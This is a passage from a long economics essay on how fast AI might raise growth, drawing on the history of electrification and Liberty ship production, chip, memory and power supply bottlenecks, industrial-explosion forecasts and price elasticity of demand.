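4. **Redesigned buildings.** Walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They placed machines in the order in which materials moved through the plant, and they could rearrange one department without shutting down the others.

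Most of the productivity gain came with the last two steps. David and Wright report that TFP in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per unit of capital rose by about half in the same decade, after falling for 40 years. By 1929, about 45 years after the first factory used an electric motor, such motors provided 78 per cent of the power that drove machinery.

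Cost explains much of the wait. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large regional power companies replaced small local plants, and this required changes in regulation and finance as well as engineering. Many firms also owned old factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric one would cost $70,000 to run plus $40,000 in interest and wear. An owner who has already paid for the old factory will keep it, because the new one would cost $10,000 a year more. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so it will choose the electric one. New methods therefore spread mainly as firms expand or wear out their old equipment.

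The surge of the 1920s also had causes unrelated to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Firms had more reason to economise on labour and keep experienced workers, and conditions were good for investing in new plants. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of wages, investment and electricity, so we can't tell how much redesigned factories would have achieved in a worse decade.

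David had already compared electricity with computers in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He was addressing economists who were puzzled that rapid innovation in microelectronics and communications had brought such slow gains in measured productivity. The history of electricity gave them a reason to be patient, since factories in 1900 also had a powerful new technology but had gained little productivity from it. But we can't use that history to predict which disappointing technologies will eventually raise productivity, because historians study the delays of the technologies that succeeded.

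### Investment that the statistics miss

Redesigning a workplace is an investment, but national accounts record little of it. Statisticians count a new machine as output in the year a manufacturer makes it, but not the weeks managers spend rearranging jobs around it or most of the time employees spend learning to use it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in 2021 that this gap makes measured productivity follow a J-shaped curve as a new technology spreads, dipping below its true level at first and later rising faster than true productivity does.

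Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it takes ten of them off their usual work to reorganise the company around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although everyone is working as hard as before and the ten are producing something valuable. When the ten return, the new arrangement lets each employee produce 1.2 units, so output rises to 120. Statisticians record a 33 per cent increase from 90 units, but the real improvement over the original level is 20 per cent, and part of that is the return on the time spent reorganising.

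The idea is useful, but it makes the early evidence hard to interpret. Low productivity growth could mean that companies are preparing for a boom or that the technology doesn't do much. To tell which, researchers can look for the hidden investment, for instance by asking companies how much staff time they spend on reorganisation.

Unrecorded investment can also hide only a limited amount of growth. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, it would have to rise each year by about 1 per cent of GDP. After ten years it would have risen by about 10 per cent of GDP, which people would surely notice. The J-curve can therefore explain a few disappointing years, or a small shortfall over a longer period, but not why explosive growth would be missing from the statistics for a decade.

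Not every new technology visibly slows the economy down before speeding it up. Antràs and Voth (2000) estimated British productivity from wages and other input prices instead of quantities, and found TFP growth close to zero between 1770 and 1800. They considered and rejected the arrival of steam as an explanation.

### Uneven progress among suppliers

Reorganising can't help a company much if its suppliers have not yet invented what it needs. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) give the example of carmakers, which had rapidly improving sensors and engine software but also needed better batteries. The Toyota Prius of 1997 still relied mainly on its petrol engine because its battery stored too little energy. Lithium-ion batteries largely removed that limit and also allowed small drones and much more computing power inside cars.

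Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether uneven progress among suppliers holds industries back in general. They took 462 American manufacturing industries over five-year periods from 1977 to 2007 and looked up how much each spent on inputs from every other industry. For each industry they then calculated its suppliers' average TFP growth and the variance of that growth, which measures how widely the suppliers differ. Their baseline estimate is

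Industry's TFP growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average growth − 0.744 × variance of suppliers' growth + other factors

If an industry buys equally from two suppliers and both raise their productivity by 10 per cent in five years, the average improvement is 10 per cent, the variance is zero, and the suppliers add 8.1 percentage points to the industry's growth. If one supplier improves by 20 per cent and the other does not improve, the average is the same, but the variance is 0.01 and the contribution falls to 7.4 points.

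The loss in this example is small, at 0.7 points over five years, but progress in the real economy was much more uneven and became more so. Computers and semiconductors advanced quickly, while drug manufacturing, organic chemicals and turbine generators were among the industries that lagged. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing TFP would have grown by about 6.5 per cent per five-year period between 1997 and 2007 if unevenness had stayed at its 1977–87 level. It actually grew by 3.3 per cent, so the estimated loss is about 0.6 percentage points a year, or roughly half of potential growth.

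A shared shock, such as a rise in the oil price, might have affected both the industries and their suppliers. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted American suppliers' progress from the same industries' progress in France, Germany and Britain, and got similar results. They also found the pattern in patents, where fields that draw on unevenly advancing areas of knowledge produce fewer patents.

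The result may still be wrong. In their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, Fernald and Piga (2023) repeated the analysis with higher-quality data that divide the economy into fewer industries, and found that uneven progress was, if anything, good for growth. They also point out that the original data do not show the well-known acceleration of productivity in the mid-1990s. But correcting some oddities in the original data made the original result stronger. Coarser data could also hide the effect, because an average for a broad industry conceals the one component that lags. The size of the loss will remain very uncertain until somebody reconciles the two sets of results.

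Even if the estimate is right for the past, we can't extend it to AI. In the earlier example of an industry with two suppliers, if one stands still while the other improves, the estimated equation implies that the industry gains only until the improving supplier's productivity has risen by about 109 per cent in five years. Any further improvement would slow the industry down. This makes little sense, since a company can ignore an improvement it has no use for, and the theory behind the equation rules it out. Like the estimates of the elasticity of substitution, the equation is based on moderate differences and may not hold for enormous ones.

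The theory also gives some reason for optimism, because if bottlenecks have held back progress elsewhere, removing them should speed it up. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes the three economists' prediction, which they call "perhaps even rash", that aggregate productivity will take off rapidly once lagging industries catch up. AI would widen the imbalance between industries if it improved only software, but narrow it if it helped the makers of batteries, chemicals and turbines.

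### Inventions that several people make at once

Batteries held back electric cars for decades, even though many clever people worked on cars. Many other advances also seem to have depended on earlier ones, and several people then made them at almost the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection. In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases.

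Coincidences like these would be very rare if each discovery had depended on one exceptional person. They suggest that once the necessary tools and ideas exist, somebody will soon take the next step. Besiroglu makes a similar point about AI. He told Patel that reasoning models now look easy to build because companies had already assembled the chips, the training data and the methods for running models cheaply, whereas in 2015 the same task would have looked insurmountable.

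But a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out everything that nobody discovered. Suppose 100 inventions are within reach of one generation, and chance determines how many people find each one, with an average of one person per invention. About 26 will have two or more inventors and would appear on a list like Ogburn and Thomas's, about 37 will have exactly one, and about 37 will have none. More reasoning would help with this last group, which can't be detected from the list.

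The same example shows where extra reasoning would stop helping. Ten times as many inventors would find nearly all 100 inventions instead of 63, a gain of less than 60 per cent. After that, progress would depend on how quickly the new inventions made others possible.

A discovery can also come before anyone is ready to use it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but biologists largely ignored them until 1900, when several botanists reached the same results independently. An AI system that had read every journal could have noticed Mendel's paper much sooner. Simultaneous discoveries show that the world rarely depended on a particular genius, but because the evidence all comes from human inventors, it can't show how much earlier a far better reasoner would have found the same things.

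### Institutions and the cost of checking

An organisation can have all the inventions it needs and still be slow to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, products built with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to move only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change, and to be especially slow where mistakes can do serious harm.

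The economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives a reason for this slowness in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). Spreadsheets do arithmetic reliably, but AI can make plausible mistakes, so someone who understands the subject has to check its work. Frey calls the time this takes a "verification tax". He gives the example of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court with citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did.

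If a lawyer needs ten hours to write a contract and four to check one that AI has written, AI makes the lawyer at most 2.5 times as productive. Faster drafting doesn't raise that limit. A more reliable system can, but only if the lawyer, the client and the court trust it enough to accept less checking.

Frey's evidence is mixed. An AI assistant raised productivity in customer support by about 14 per cent on average and helped new workers most. In another trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer with AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and technical workers in a later METR survey reported substantial gains, so its result is weak evidence about current systems. Programs are also unusually easy to test, so Frey's argument applies better to medicine, finance and engineering, where someone must take legal responsibility and errors may stay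 hidden for years. He expects AI's potential to remain limited until regulators, insurers, courts and professional bodies agree on how much checking is enough.

Governments face a related difficulty. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama distinguishes between what a state sets out to do and its capacity to do it. A city may have a good plan for a railway but lack the land, permits, competent contractors or support from people along the route. AI could improve the plan and speed up the paperwork, but it couldn't settle a dispute between residents who want the railway and those who don't, because the dispute is over interests rather than facts.

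Past rates of institutional change don't set a firm limit on future ones, however, because institutions can move quickly when they want to. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the start of the pandemic because everybody could see the harm in waiting. If AI made delay as harmful in other fields, countries that changed their rules early would gain a large advantage, and others might follow.

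### What AI can do that electric motors could not

People who expect fast growth can reasonably argue that AI could bring about these changes faster than the precedents suggest. Engineers had to work out new factory layouts for the electric motor, and each industry needed its own engineers. An AI system as capable as a good engineer could work on the missing inventions in every industry at once, and its copies could share what they learned. It can also read a company's documents, use the same software as the staff and take instructions in ordinary language, so the company might not have to rebuild its workplace for AI any more than it does for a new employee.

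How much this helps depends on the cause of the delay.

| Cause of delay in the past | What capable AI could remove | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers didn't understand the technology well, as with high-pressure steam | Much of the search for theories and designs | Tests of the designs |
| Firms had to invent new layouts and jobs | Most of the planning and the writing of software | Staff and managers who must agree to the changes |
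| Old equipment still worked | Most of the wait in offices, which already have computers | The wait in factories, transport and buildings |
| Makers and users waited for each other | Some of the cost of developing uses | Doubt about whether others will invest |
| Industries needed shared networks, such as power grids | Design work and some administration | Construction |
| Nobody knew who would be liable for mistakes | Drafting of rules and collection of evidence | Decisions by courts, insurers and legislators |

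Offices should therefore change faster than factories did. The owner kept the old factory because a new building would have cost $40,000 a year. If an AI system needs no new building, a saving of $30,000 a year justifies adopting it at once, provided the system costs less than that.

The comparison with a new employee holds only when AI can do a whole job. Erdil pointed out to Patel that booking flights and hotels is a small part of what a travel agent does, so a system that books them doesn't replace the agent. A company that uses it has to divide the job differently, decide who checks the bookings and perhaps retrain the staff. This is like group drive, in which firms fitted a new technology into an old arrangement and gained only a little. Adoption might be slow while AI can do only parts of jobs and speed up suddenly when it can do whole jobs.

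Working on every industry at once also shortens some delays more than others. Suppose ten industries each need five inventions, each invention takes two years, and each builds on the previous one in its industry. One team would need 100 years to finish, while ten teams, one per industry, would need ten years. A thousand teams would still need about ten years unless they could shorten the individual steps, which is hard when a step is a physical test, such as finding out whether a new battery still works after five years of use.

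Removing even part of the delay would have a large effect on growth. Suppose a technology will eventually double output. If the gain arrives over 40 years, as it might have with electricity, it adds about 1.7 per cent a year to growth. If half of that time was spent working out what to do, and AI eliminated that half, the same gain would arrive in 20 years and add about 3.5 per cent a year. Nobody knows how the 40 years were divided between thinking and building. But growth of 10 per cent a year, which doubles output in about seven years, would leave very little time to replace factories, vehicles and power stations that owners normally keep for decades.

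## Supply chains for chips, power and machines

Running more AI takes more computers, and their parts come from a long chain of suppliers, some of which have no competitors. AI companies have a lot of money and want these parts soon, so their demand is a test of how quickly industry can expand. If machine reasoning can speed up physical production anywhere, it should do so here, because the buyers own the best AI models and have a strong incentive to use them to increase supply.

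### The chain behind one more AI computer

Adding AI capacity starts with a data centre, a building that supplies thousands of computers with power and cooling. The computers do most of their work on accelerators, chips that carry out many calculations at once. Several companies, led by Nvidia, design accelerators, but they depend on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. An analyst says of TSMC in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) that "Every leading AI chip still runs through its factories".

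An accelerator also needs memory chips, called DRAM, to hold the data it is working on. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of them. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks of memory on a single base. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the company expands its packaging capacity greatly every year and still cannot fully meet demand (NOWnews, *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展*, 2026).

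Manufacturers print the circuits of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. ASML sold 17 of these machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The company expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that customers already want to reserve machines for the end of the decade.

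The finished data centre also needs electricity, which requires a grid connection, transformers to change the voltage and, increasingly, new gas turbines to generate power.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Many builders | 2–3 years |
| Accelerator | Several designers, one leading manufacturer | About 2 years or more for a new factory |
| Memory | Three large makers | About 2 years or more for a new factory |
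| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel as a rival | A year or more for a new plant |
| EUV lithography machine | ASML | More than a year |
| Grid connection | One local network operator | Often several years |
| Large gas turbine | Three large makers | About 4 years |
| Large transformer | A few international makers | Up to 4 years |

The International Energy Agency (IEA) gave the figures for data centres and transformers in 2025. The turbine figure comes from the American maker GE Vernova, which expected to end 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations and planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year. A JPMorgan analyst quoted in trend's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) thinks ASML has probably sold all its EUV lithography machines for 2027. Chip factories also take time to equip after construction ends. TSMC has finished its second building in Arizona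 but is still installing equipment and expects to start volume production in the third quarter of 2027.

Many of these waits overlap, so a project takes about as long as its slowest part. If the transformer takes four years to arrive, finishing the building in one year instead of three doesn't complete the project any sooner.

### How to tell which input is holding things back

A constraint is binding if relaxing it a little would raise output. Nobody can observe this directly in a whole industry, but there are signs that an input is a binding constraint: its price rises, buyers wait longer for it, and its owners collect a growing share of the industry's income. Jones argues more generally that weak links earn high returns because they are the source of scarcity, and he gives ASML's machines as an example.

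Each of these signs can mislead. A few large suppliers can raise prices by holding back output, and nervous buyers can lengthen a queue by placing the same order with several suppliers. It helps to look at all the signs together and to check whether the quantity supplied rises when the price does.

The supply of memory chips has clearly responded very little to an enormous rise in price. The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a further rise of 55 to 60 per cent in the next, as Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports. By the third quarter of 2026, world DRAM revenue was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, but shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.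 The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, though part of the increase reflects a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

Large cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have also signed long-term contracts to secure memory chips. Some of these contracts limit price changes, so average contract prices probably understate the shortage, as a TrendForce analysis in UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%* (2026) suggests. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that unnamed industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two to three quarters. A fall of that size is hard to reconcile with shipments that were still growing slightly in the third quarter, so the sources may be describing what is left for smaller customers after the cloud companies take their share.

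TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory, including the flash chips used for storage, will take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027. It forecasts that their total capital spending will rise by 50 per cent in 2027. These figures imply that the companies would spend more than twice as much on memory in 2027 as in 2026, and about 9 per cent less on everything else. A 50 per cent rise in spending could therefore buy much less than 50 per cent more computing.

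Market power may explain some of this, since the three memory makers gain from restricting supply. But they are also buying much more equipment, which suggests they are not determined to keep output low. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75 per cent in 2026.

TSMC and ASML have long waiting lists and almost no competition for their best products, yet their profit margins have risen only moderately. TSMC's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) rose from 59.5 to 66.4 per cent in a year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. ASML's rose from 51.6 per cent, reported in ASML (2025), to 57.5 per cent a year later. These suppliers seem to ration their customers partly by making them wait, so someone who looked only at prices would notice the shortage in memory but miss the one in lithography.

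### Why electricity is scarce but still a small cost

Electricity for data centres is also short, and waiting times again show the shortage better than prices do. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power station completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after its developer requested a grid connection, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. The IEA found in 2025 that waits for large transformers had almost doubled since 2021 and their prices had risen by about 75 per cent since 2019.

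Prices have also risen, most visibly the payments that power stations receive for promising to be available. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, sets these payments by auction. They rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. PJM calculated that the price would have reached about $530 without a legal cap, and the auction still secured about 6.6 gigawatts less than PJM wanted. The annual bill rose from $2.2 billion to $16.4 billion, with much of the money going to existing power stations. PJM's independent monitor attributes a large part of the increase to data centres, though the closure of old plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

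For an AI company, however, electricity costs little compared with the machines it runs. A 1-gigawatt data centre might hold $30 billion of equipment that lasts five years, or $6 billion a year. Running it at full power for a year costs about $0.5 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the price of power tripled, total costs would rise by about a sixth, but a year without power would waste $6 billion of equipment, so companies will pay a lot to avoid the queue. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first 100,000 accelerators in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty appliance factory and bringing in gas turbines. Local groups objected that it was running turbines without the proper air permits.

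### Delays, speed limits and ceilings

People on both sides of the growth dispute cite such shortages, but shortages can limit an industry in different ways. Some delay output, as when a data centre opens two years late but may then produce as much as planned. Others cap output, as when a site can never draw more than 1 gigawatt. A shortage can also limit the rate of growth. If an essential supplier can expand by only 30 per cent a year, its customers can't grow much faster for long, but output can still rise almost 14-fold in a decade.

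ASML seems to be a speed limit of this kind. It plans to expand capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years, a total increase of 69 per cent, and is looking for ways to add more in 2028. The number of lithography machines in use can grow even if ASML's annual output doesn't, because the old ones keep working.

The memory shortage looks more like a long delay than a permanent limit. TrendForce expects price increases to shrink during 2027, from 5–10 per cent in the first quarter to 0–5 per cent in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Compounded over the year, its quarterly forecasts imply that prices will be 8 to 31 per cent higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Memory would still be very expensive, so slower price rises don't mean the shortage is over. But high prices have already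 prompted investment in new factories, and supply should eventually catch up unless demand keeps growing faster.

The industry has expanded very fast during these shortages. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count made after first-quarter results. TSMC budgeted $60–64 billion for 2026 and expects its dollar sales to rise 44 per cent. It is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

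A shortage therefore shows only that demand has grown faster than supply. Supply may also be growing very fast, so the queue for lithography machines isn't evidence of slow growth. But the 3.3-fold growth can't be extrapolated very far, because much of it came from diverting existing capacity. Memory makers have moved production from phones and personal computers to servers, and UDN reports that smartphone output is shrinking as a result. Once there is no more capacity to divert from other products, the supply for AI can grow only if the whole chain grows.

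### A factory city in the desert

In his conversation with Besiroglu and Erdil, Patel asked whether AI might bypass the existing economy altogether. He suggested that very intelligent systems could go to the desert and build a manufacturing city like Shenzhen in China, with robot factories that would build more robot factories. They could also build laboratories for any experiments they needed. Patel imagined this robot economy growing by 10,000 per cent a year while the rest of the world carried on as before.

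Erdil thought this much more plausible than a software-only intelligence explosion, because hardware would expand along with software. But he objected that the city would have to copy far more than its own factories, because robots need chips and the semiconductor industry draws on materials and equipment from all over the world. Doubling or tripling that whole network would be very hard even for a place with Shenzhen's manufacturing skills. The city would also lack data that future models may need and can collect only by working in many different businesses.

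He conceded that a self-sustaining loop could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city. But the smallest possible loop isn't the most efficient one. Besiroglu added that AI would do better to use existing suppliers and markets than to set up on an island by itself.

TSMC's factories abroad are a small test of Erdil's argument. The company knows better than anyone how to make advanced chips, and it has customers and government support in the United States. It still expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. TSMC can afford that to copy one part of the supply chain. But the Arizona factories still rely on ASML's machines and on other suppliers abroad, so we can't infer much from their cost about what a self-sufficient city would have to pay.

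Nobody would need a separate copy in the desert if AI and robots expanded all the industries in the chain together.

### Factories that build more factories

Researchers at Forethought call this possibility an industrial explosion. They expect it to start with AI systems directing human workers, move on to robots and factories that reproduce without people, and end with machines that build things atom by atom. The speed of the second stage depends on how long a set of factories takes to copy itself.

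In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving estimates from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He calculates how fast industry could grow if labour were free, using input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Free labour would let a factory business grow much faster. Suppose a plant worth $100 million earns $100 million a year after paying for materials and repairs, and spends $60 million of that on wages. If the owner invests the remaining $40 million in more plants, the business doubles in about two years. If labour were free, the owner could invest the full $100 million and double the business in one year. But the plants that make its materials and machines must grow at the same rate, and the tables make it possible to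 include them.

In Forethought's podcast *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder argues that the economy could double every year even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation. He also thinks that people in a fast-growing economy would prefer cheap, disposable infrastructure. If a durable building costs $100 million and a flimsy one that lasts only five years costs $50 million, choosing the flimsy one saves $50 million now. In an economy that doubles every year, that saving grows to $1.6 billion by the time the building needs replacing.

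The main difficulty is construction time. A wait of two years for one data centre is only a delay, but a wait of two years for every new generation of factories slows growth permanently. If factories would double every year when new ones started work at once, and each instead takes T years from order to first output, the growth rate g satisfies

g = 0.69 × e^(−gT)

where 0.69 is the continuous growth rate that doubles output in a year.

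| Years from order to output (T) | Time to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 years | 100% |
| 1 | 1.6 years | 56% |
| 2 | 2.0 years | 41% |
| 4 | 2.7 years | 29% |

If every step involved the four-year wait for a large turbine or transformer, growth would still be about 29 per cent a year, close to the 30 per cent that Besiroglu and Erdil forecast. But much of today's wait is time spent in a queue before manufacturing starts. Automated turbine factories could shorten the queue, although they would have to be built first.

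In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for robot numbers doubling in as little as a week. Manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it, so each generation of robots could reproduce faster than the last. The result depends heavily on how much faster each generation is. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, robots would be doubling every week after about five years, and their number would have grown 260,000-fold. If each doubling takes only 10 per cent less time, reaching the same speed takes nearly ten years and a 270-billion-fold increase. A million robots would become 270,000 trillion, and limited materials or energy would surely stop the growth long before that.

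Better reasoning could raise the starting point. AI systems that learned ten times as much from each robot as human engineers do would need only a tenth as many robots to reach a given speed, which saves three or four doublings. But if they learned no more from each later doubling than people would, the acceleration would stay the same. Weekly doubling could also last only a short time before reaching some physical limit, since twenty weeks of it would multiply the number of robots a million times.

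### Merchant ships in the Second World War

Patel asked Erdil for a historical case of a country having to expand production quickly without some important inputs, such as building bombers without enough aluminium. Erdil replied that materials can often replace one another, with some drawbacks. For example, builders could use a worse metal and accept a plane that burns more fuel. He thought a shortage of labour or capital would be harder to make up for.

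American shipbuilding fits Patel's description well. German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them, so the United States built Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels with one standard design. Frederic Lane describes the effort in *Ships for Victory* (1951), the official history. In 1941 the first Liberty ship took about eight months from the laying of the keel to delivery. By 1943 the average was about six weeks. Shipyards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, and assembled large sections away from the slipway so that several crews could work at once. American merchant ship output rose from about 1 million tons of carrying capacity in 1941 to 8 million in 1942 and 19 million in 1943.

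Modern steam turbines and their gears remained scarce because the navy needed them, so the designers gave the Liberty ship an old-fashioned piston engine, which many ordinary engineering firms could make. This engine limited the ship to about 11 knots, but it let production go ahead. Nobody found a similar substitute for steel plate. In 1942 the government cancelled a contract for 200 ships at a new yard in New Orleans because there wasn't enough steel to build them.

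Haste also lowered quality. Some hulls cracked in cold water, and a few ships broke in two, before researchers established that the steel became brittle at low temperatures and that cracks could run across a welded hull. The economist Peter Thompson later found that new equipment and lower quality explained part of the productivity gain that earlier studies had credited to learning.

A 19-fold rise in two years is faster than anything in Binder's forecast. But the shipyards could take workers and steel from other uses, and the government stopped civilian car production entirely. The whole American economy grew much more slowly, by 17 to 19 per cent a year from 1941 to 1943, even though it started with many unemployed workers. A favoured industry can grow far faster than the economy that supplies it, and today's AI industry is in a similar position.

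### What better reasoning can speed up

The design of the Liberty ship's engine got around a scarce part, and AI could probably find many similar solutions. Some of the recent growth in chip supply has come from using existing equipment better. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, the discs from which chips are cut. TSMC is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one. Programmers can also reduce the need for memory by storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the space they take up, usually with little loss of accuracy.

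Better scheduling could ease the power shortage. Power systems are built to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if those users gave up 0.25 per cent of their annual consumption at the busiest times. A data centre could do this by postponing work or moving it to another region. The estimate suggests that part of the shortage comes from inflexible use, but it doesn't cover limits on local power lines, so some sites would still have to wait for construction.

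Better scheduling can't fully make up for having the wrong mix of parts and equipment. UDN reports that memory makers tried to supply more of the smaller server modules their customers wanted, but they lacked components, had too little packaging and testing capacity, and couldn't easily change what their wafer lines produced. A perfect production plan would have increased output from their existing facilities but wouldn't have added new ones.

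Reasoning helps less when a project is waiting for land or permission, as in the earlier example of a city railway. AI can prepare an application in a day, but it can't shorten the legal period for public objections. The government could, if it decided that the extra output was worth the loss of scrutiny.

Mining faces almost all these difficulties. The IEA found in 2021 that major mines took more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Better analysis of geological surveys might help find deposits sooner, and better chemistry might make poorer ore worth using. This is one reason to agree with Binder that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. Developers would still have to drill samples, obtain permits, build a road and a power line, and remove the rock above the ore. Robots could work on the site day and night, but opening a mine in half the usual time would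 still take about eight years.

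## Whether buyers exist for the extra output

Opening a mine eight years sooner is profitable only if there are buyers for the metal. Besiroglu's fourth condition for faster growth was demand, which people in this debate use to mean how much more of one product people buy when it gets cheaper, what people spend their money on as they grow richer, or whether total spending keeps up with everything the economy could produce. Demand can fall short in one of these senses without falling short in the others. For example, a household with all the light bulbs it needs may still want a holiday.

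### How much more people buy at a lower price

The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If the elasticity, ε, stays constant and a product's price falls to a tenth, then

Quantity multiplies by 10^ε, and spending multiplies by 10^(ε − 1)

| Price elasticity (ε) | Quantity sold | Total spending on the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls by about two thirds |
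| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 2 | 100 times | 10 times |

If automation cuts the labour needed per unit by the same proportion as the price, employment in the industry changes in proportion to total spending on its product. If both fall by 90%, the industry would lose about two thirds of its workers at a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, but would need ten times as many at an elasticity of 2.

The economist James Bessen shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that the American textile, steel and car industries all added jobs for decades while their productivity rose fast, then later lost jobs. Makers of woven cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, and steel employment fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of this, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand.

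Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* (2017) used two centuries of data on the three industries and found that demand was highly elastic at first and later became less so. He explains why in a VoxEU article of the same name. People put a product to every use that is worth more to them than its price. When cloth is expensive, a small price cut makes many new uses worthwhile, such as a second shirt. Once wardrobes are full, few new uses remain, so the elasticity drops below one and employment starts to fall.

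Cheap AI could therefore have opposite effects in related industries. Most people need only one tax return a year, however little it costs, but many families who can't afford a private tutor would hire one at a tenth of the price.

In *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006), Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that between 1800 and 2000 the price of lighting in the United Kingdom fell about 3,000-fold while use per person rose 6,500-fold, so spending on light per person roughly doubled. Light still became a small part of the economy, because average income rose 15-fold and people spent the rest on other things. The economist Luis Garicano, quoted in the blog post *AI and economic growth* (2025), uses artificial light to argue that demand has limits, but his guess about how much its use has grown looks far too low compared with these estimates. He guesses that people use perhaps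 100 times as much light as in 1800, after a roughly 40,000-fold fall in price, which would mean a price elasticity of about 0.4.

### What people buy instead

Customers keep what they save when a product gets cheaper. A family that spent $5,000 a year on a service with an elasticity of 0.5 would spend about $1,600 after the price fell to a tenth, leaving $3,400 for other things. The consultancy Capital Economics similarly argues that when AI puts middlemen out of business, they lose spending power but their former customers gain it. Growth then depends on whether the industries that receive this money can expand.

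As in Baumol's cost disease, a fast-growing industry adds less to GDP growth as its share of spending falls. If machine-made output grows by 30 per cent a year and nothing else grows, GDP grows by 18 per cent when people spend 60 per cent of their money on machine-made products, but by 3 per cent when they spend 10 per cent. If demand for those products is inelastic, people spend a smaller share of their money on them as prices fall, so GDP growth slows.

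Some of the money will go to land in good locations, which nobody can make more of, and some to services that people want other people to provide. Moll and Imas call these services "relational goods" and count them among the obstacles to double-digit growth. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle (2026) predicts that value will shift towards human relationships, trust and perhaps handmade things once machines can produce almost everything else cheaply.

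It is hard to predict how far this shift will go, because people have rarely been able to choose between a human and an equally good machine. The history of music is a reason not to assume they will keep choosing humans. Before recording, people could hear music only when somebody played it. Concerts have survived, but recordings now account for nearly all listening. Similarly, some patients who insist on a human therapist today may change their minds if a machine does the job as well for a hundredth of the price.

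### What the new capability is for

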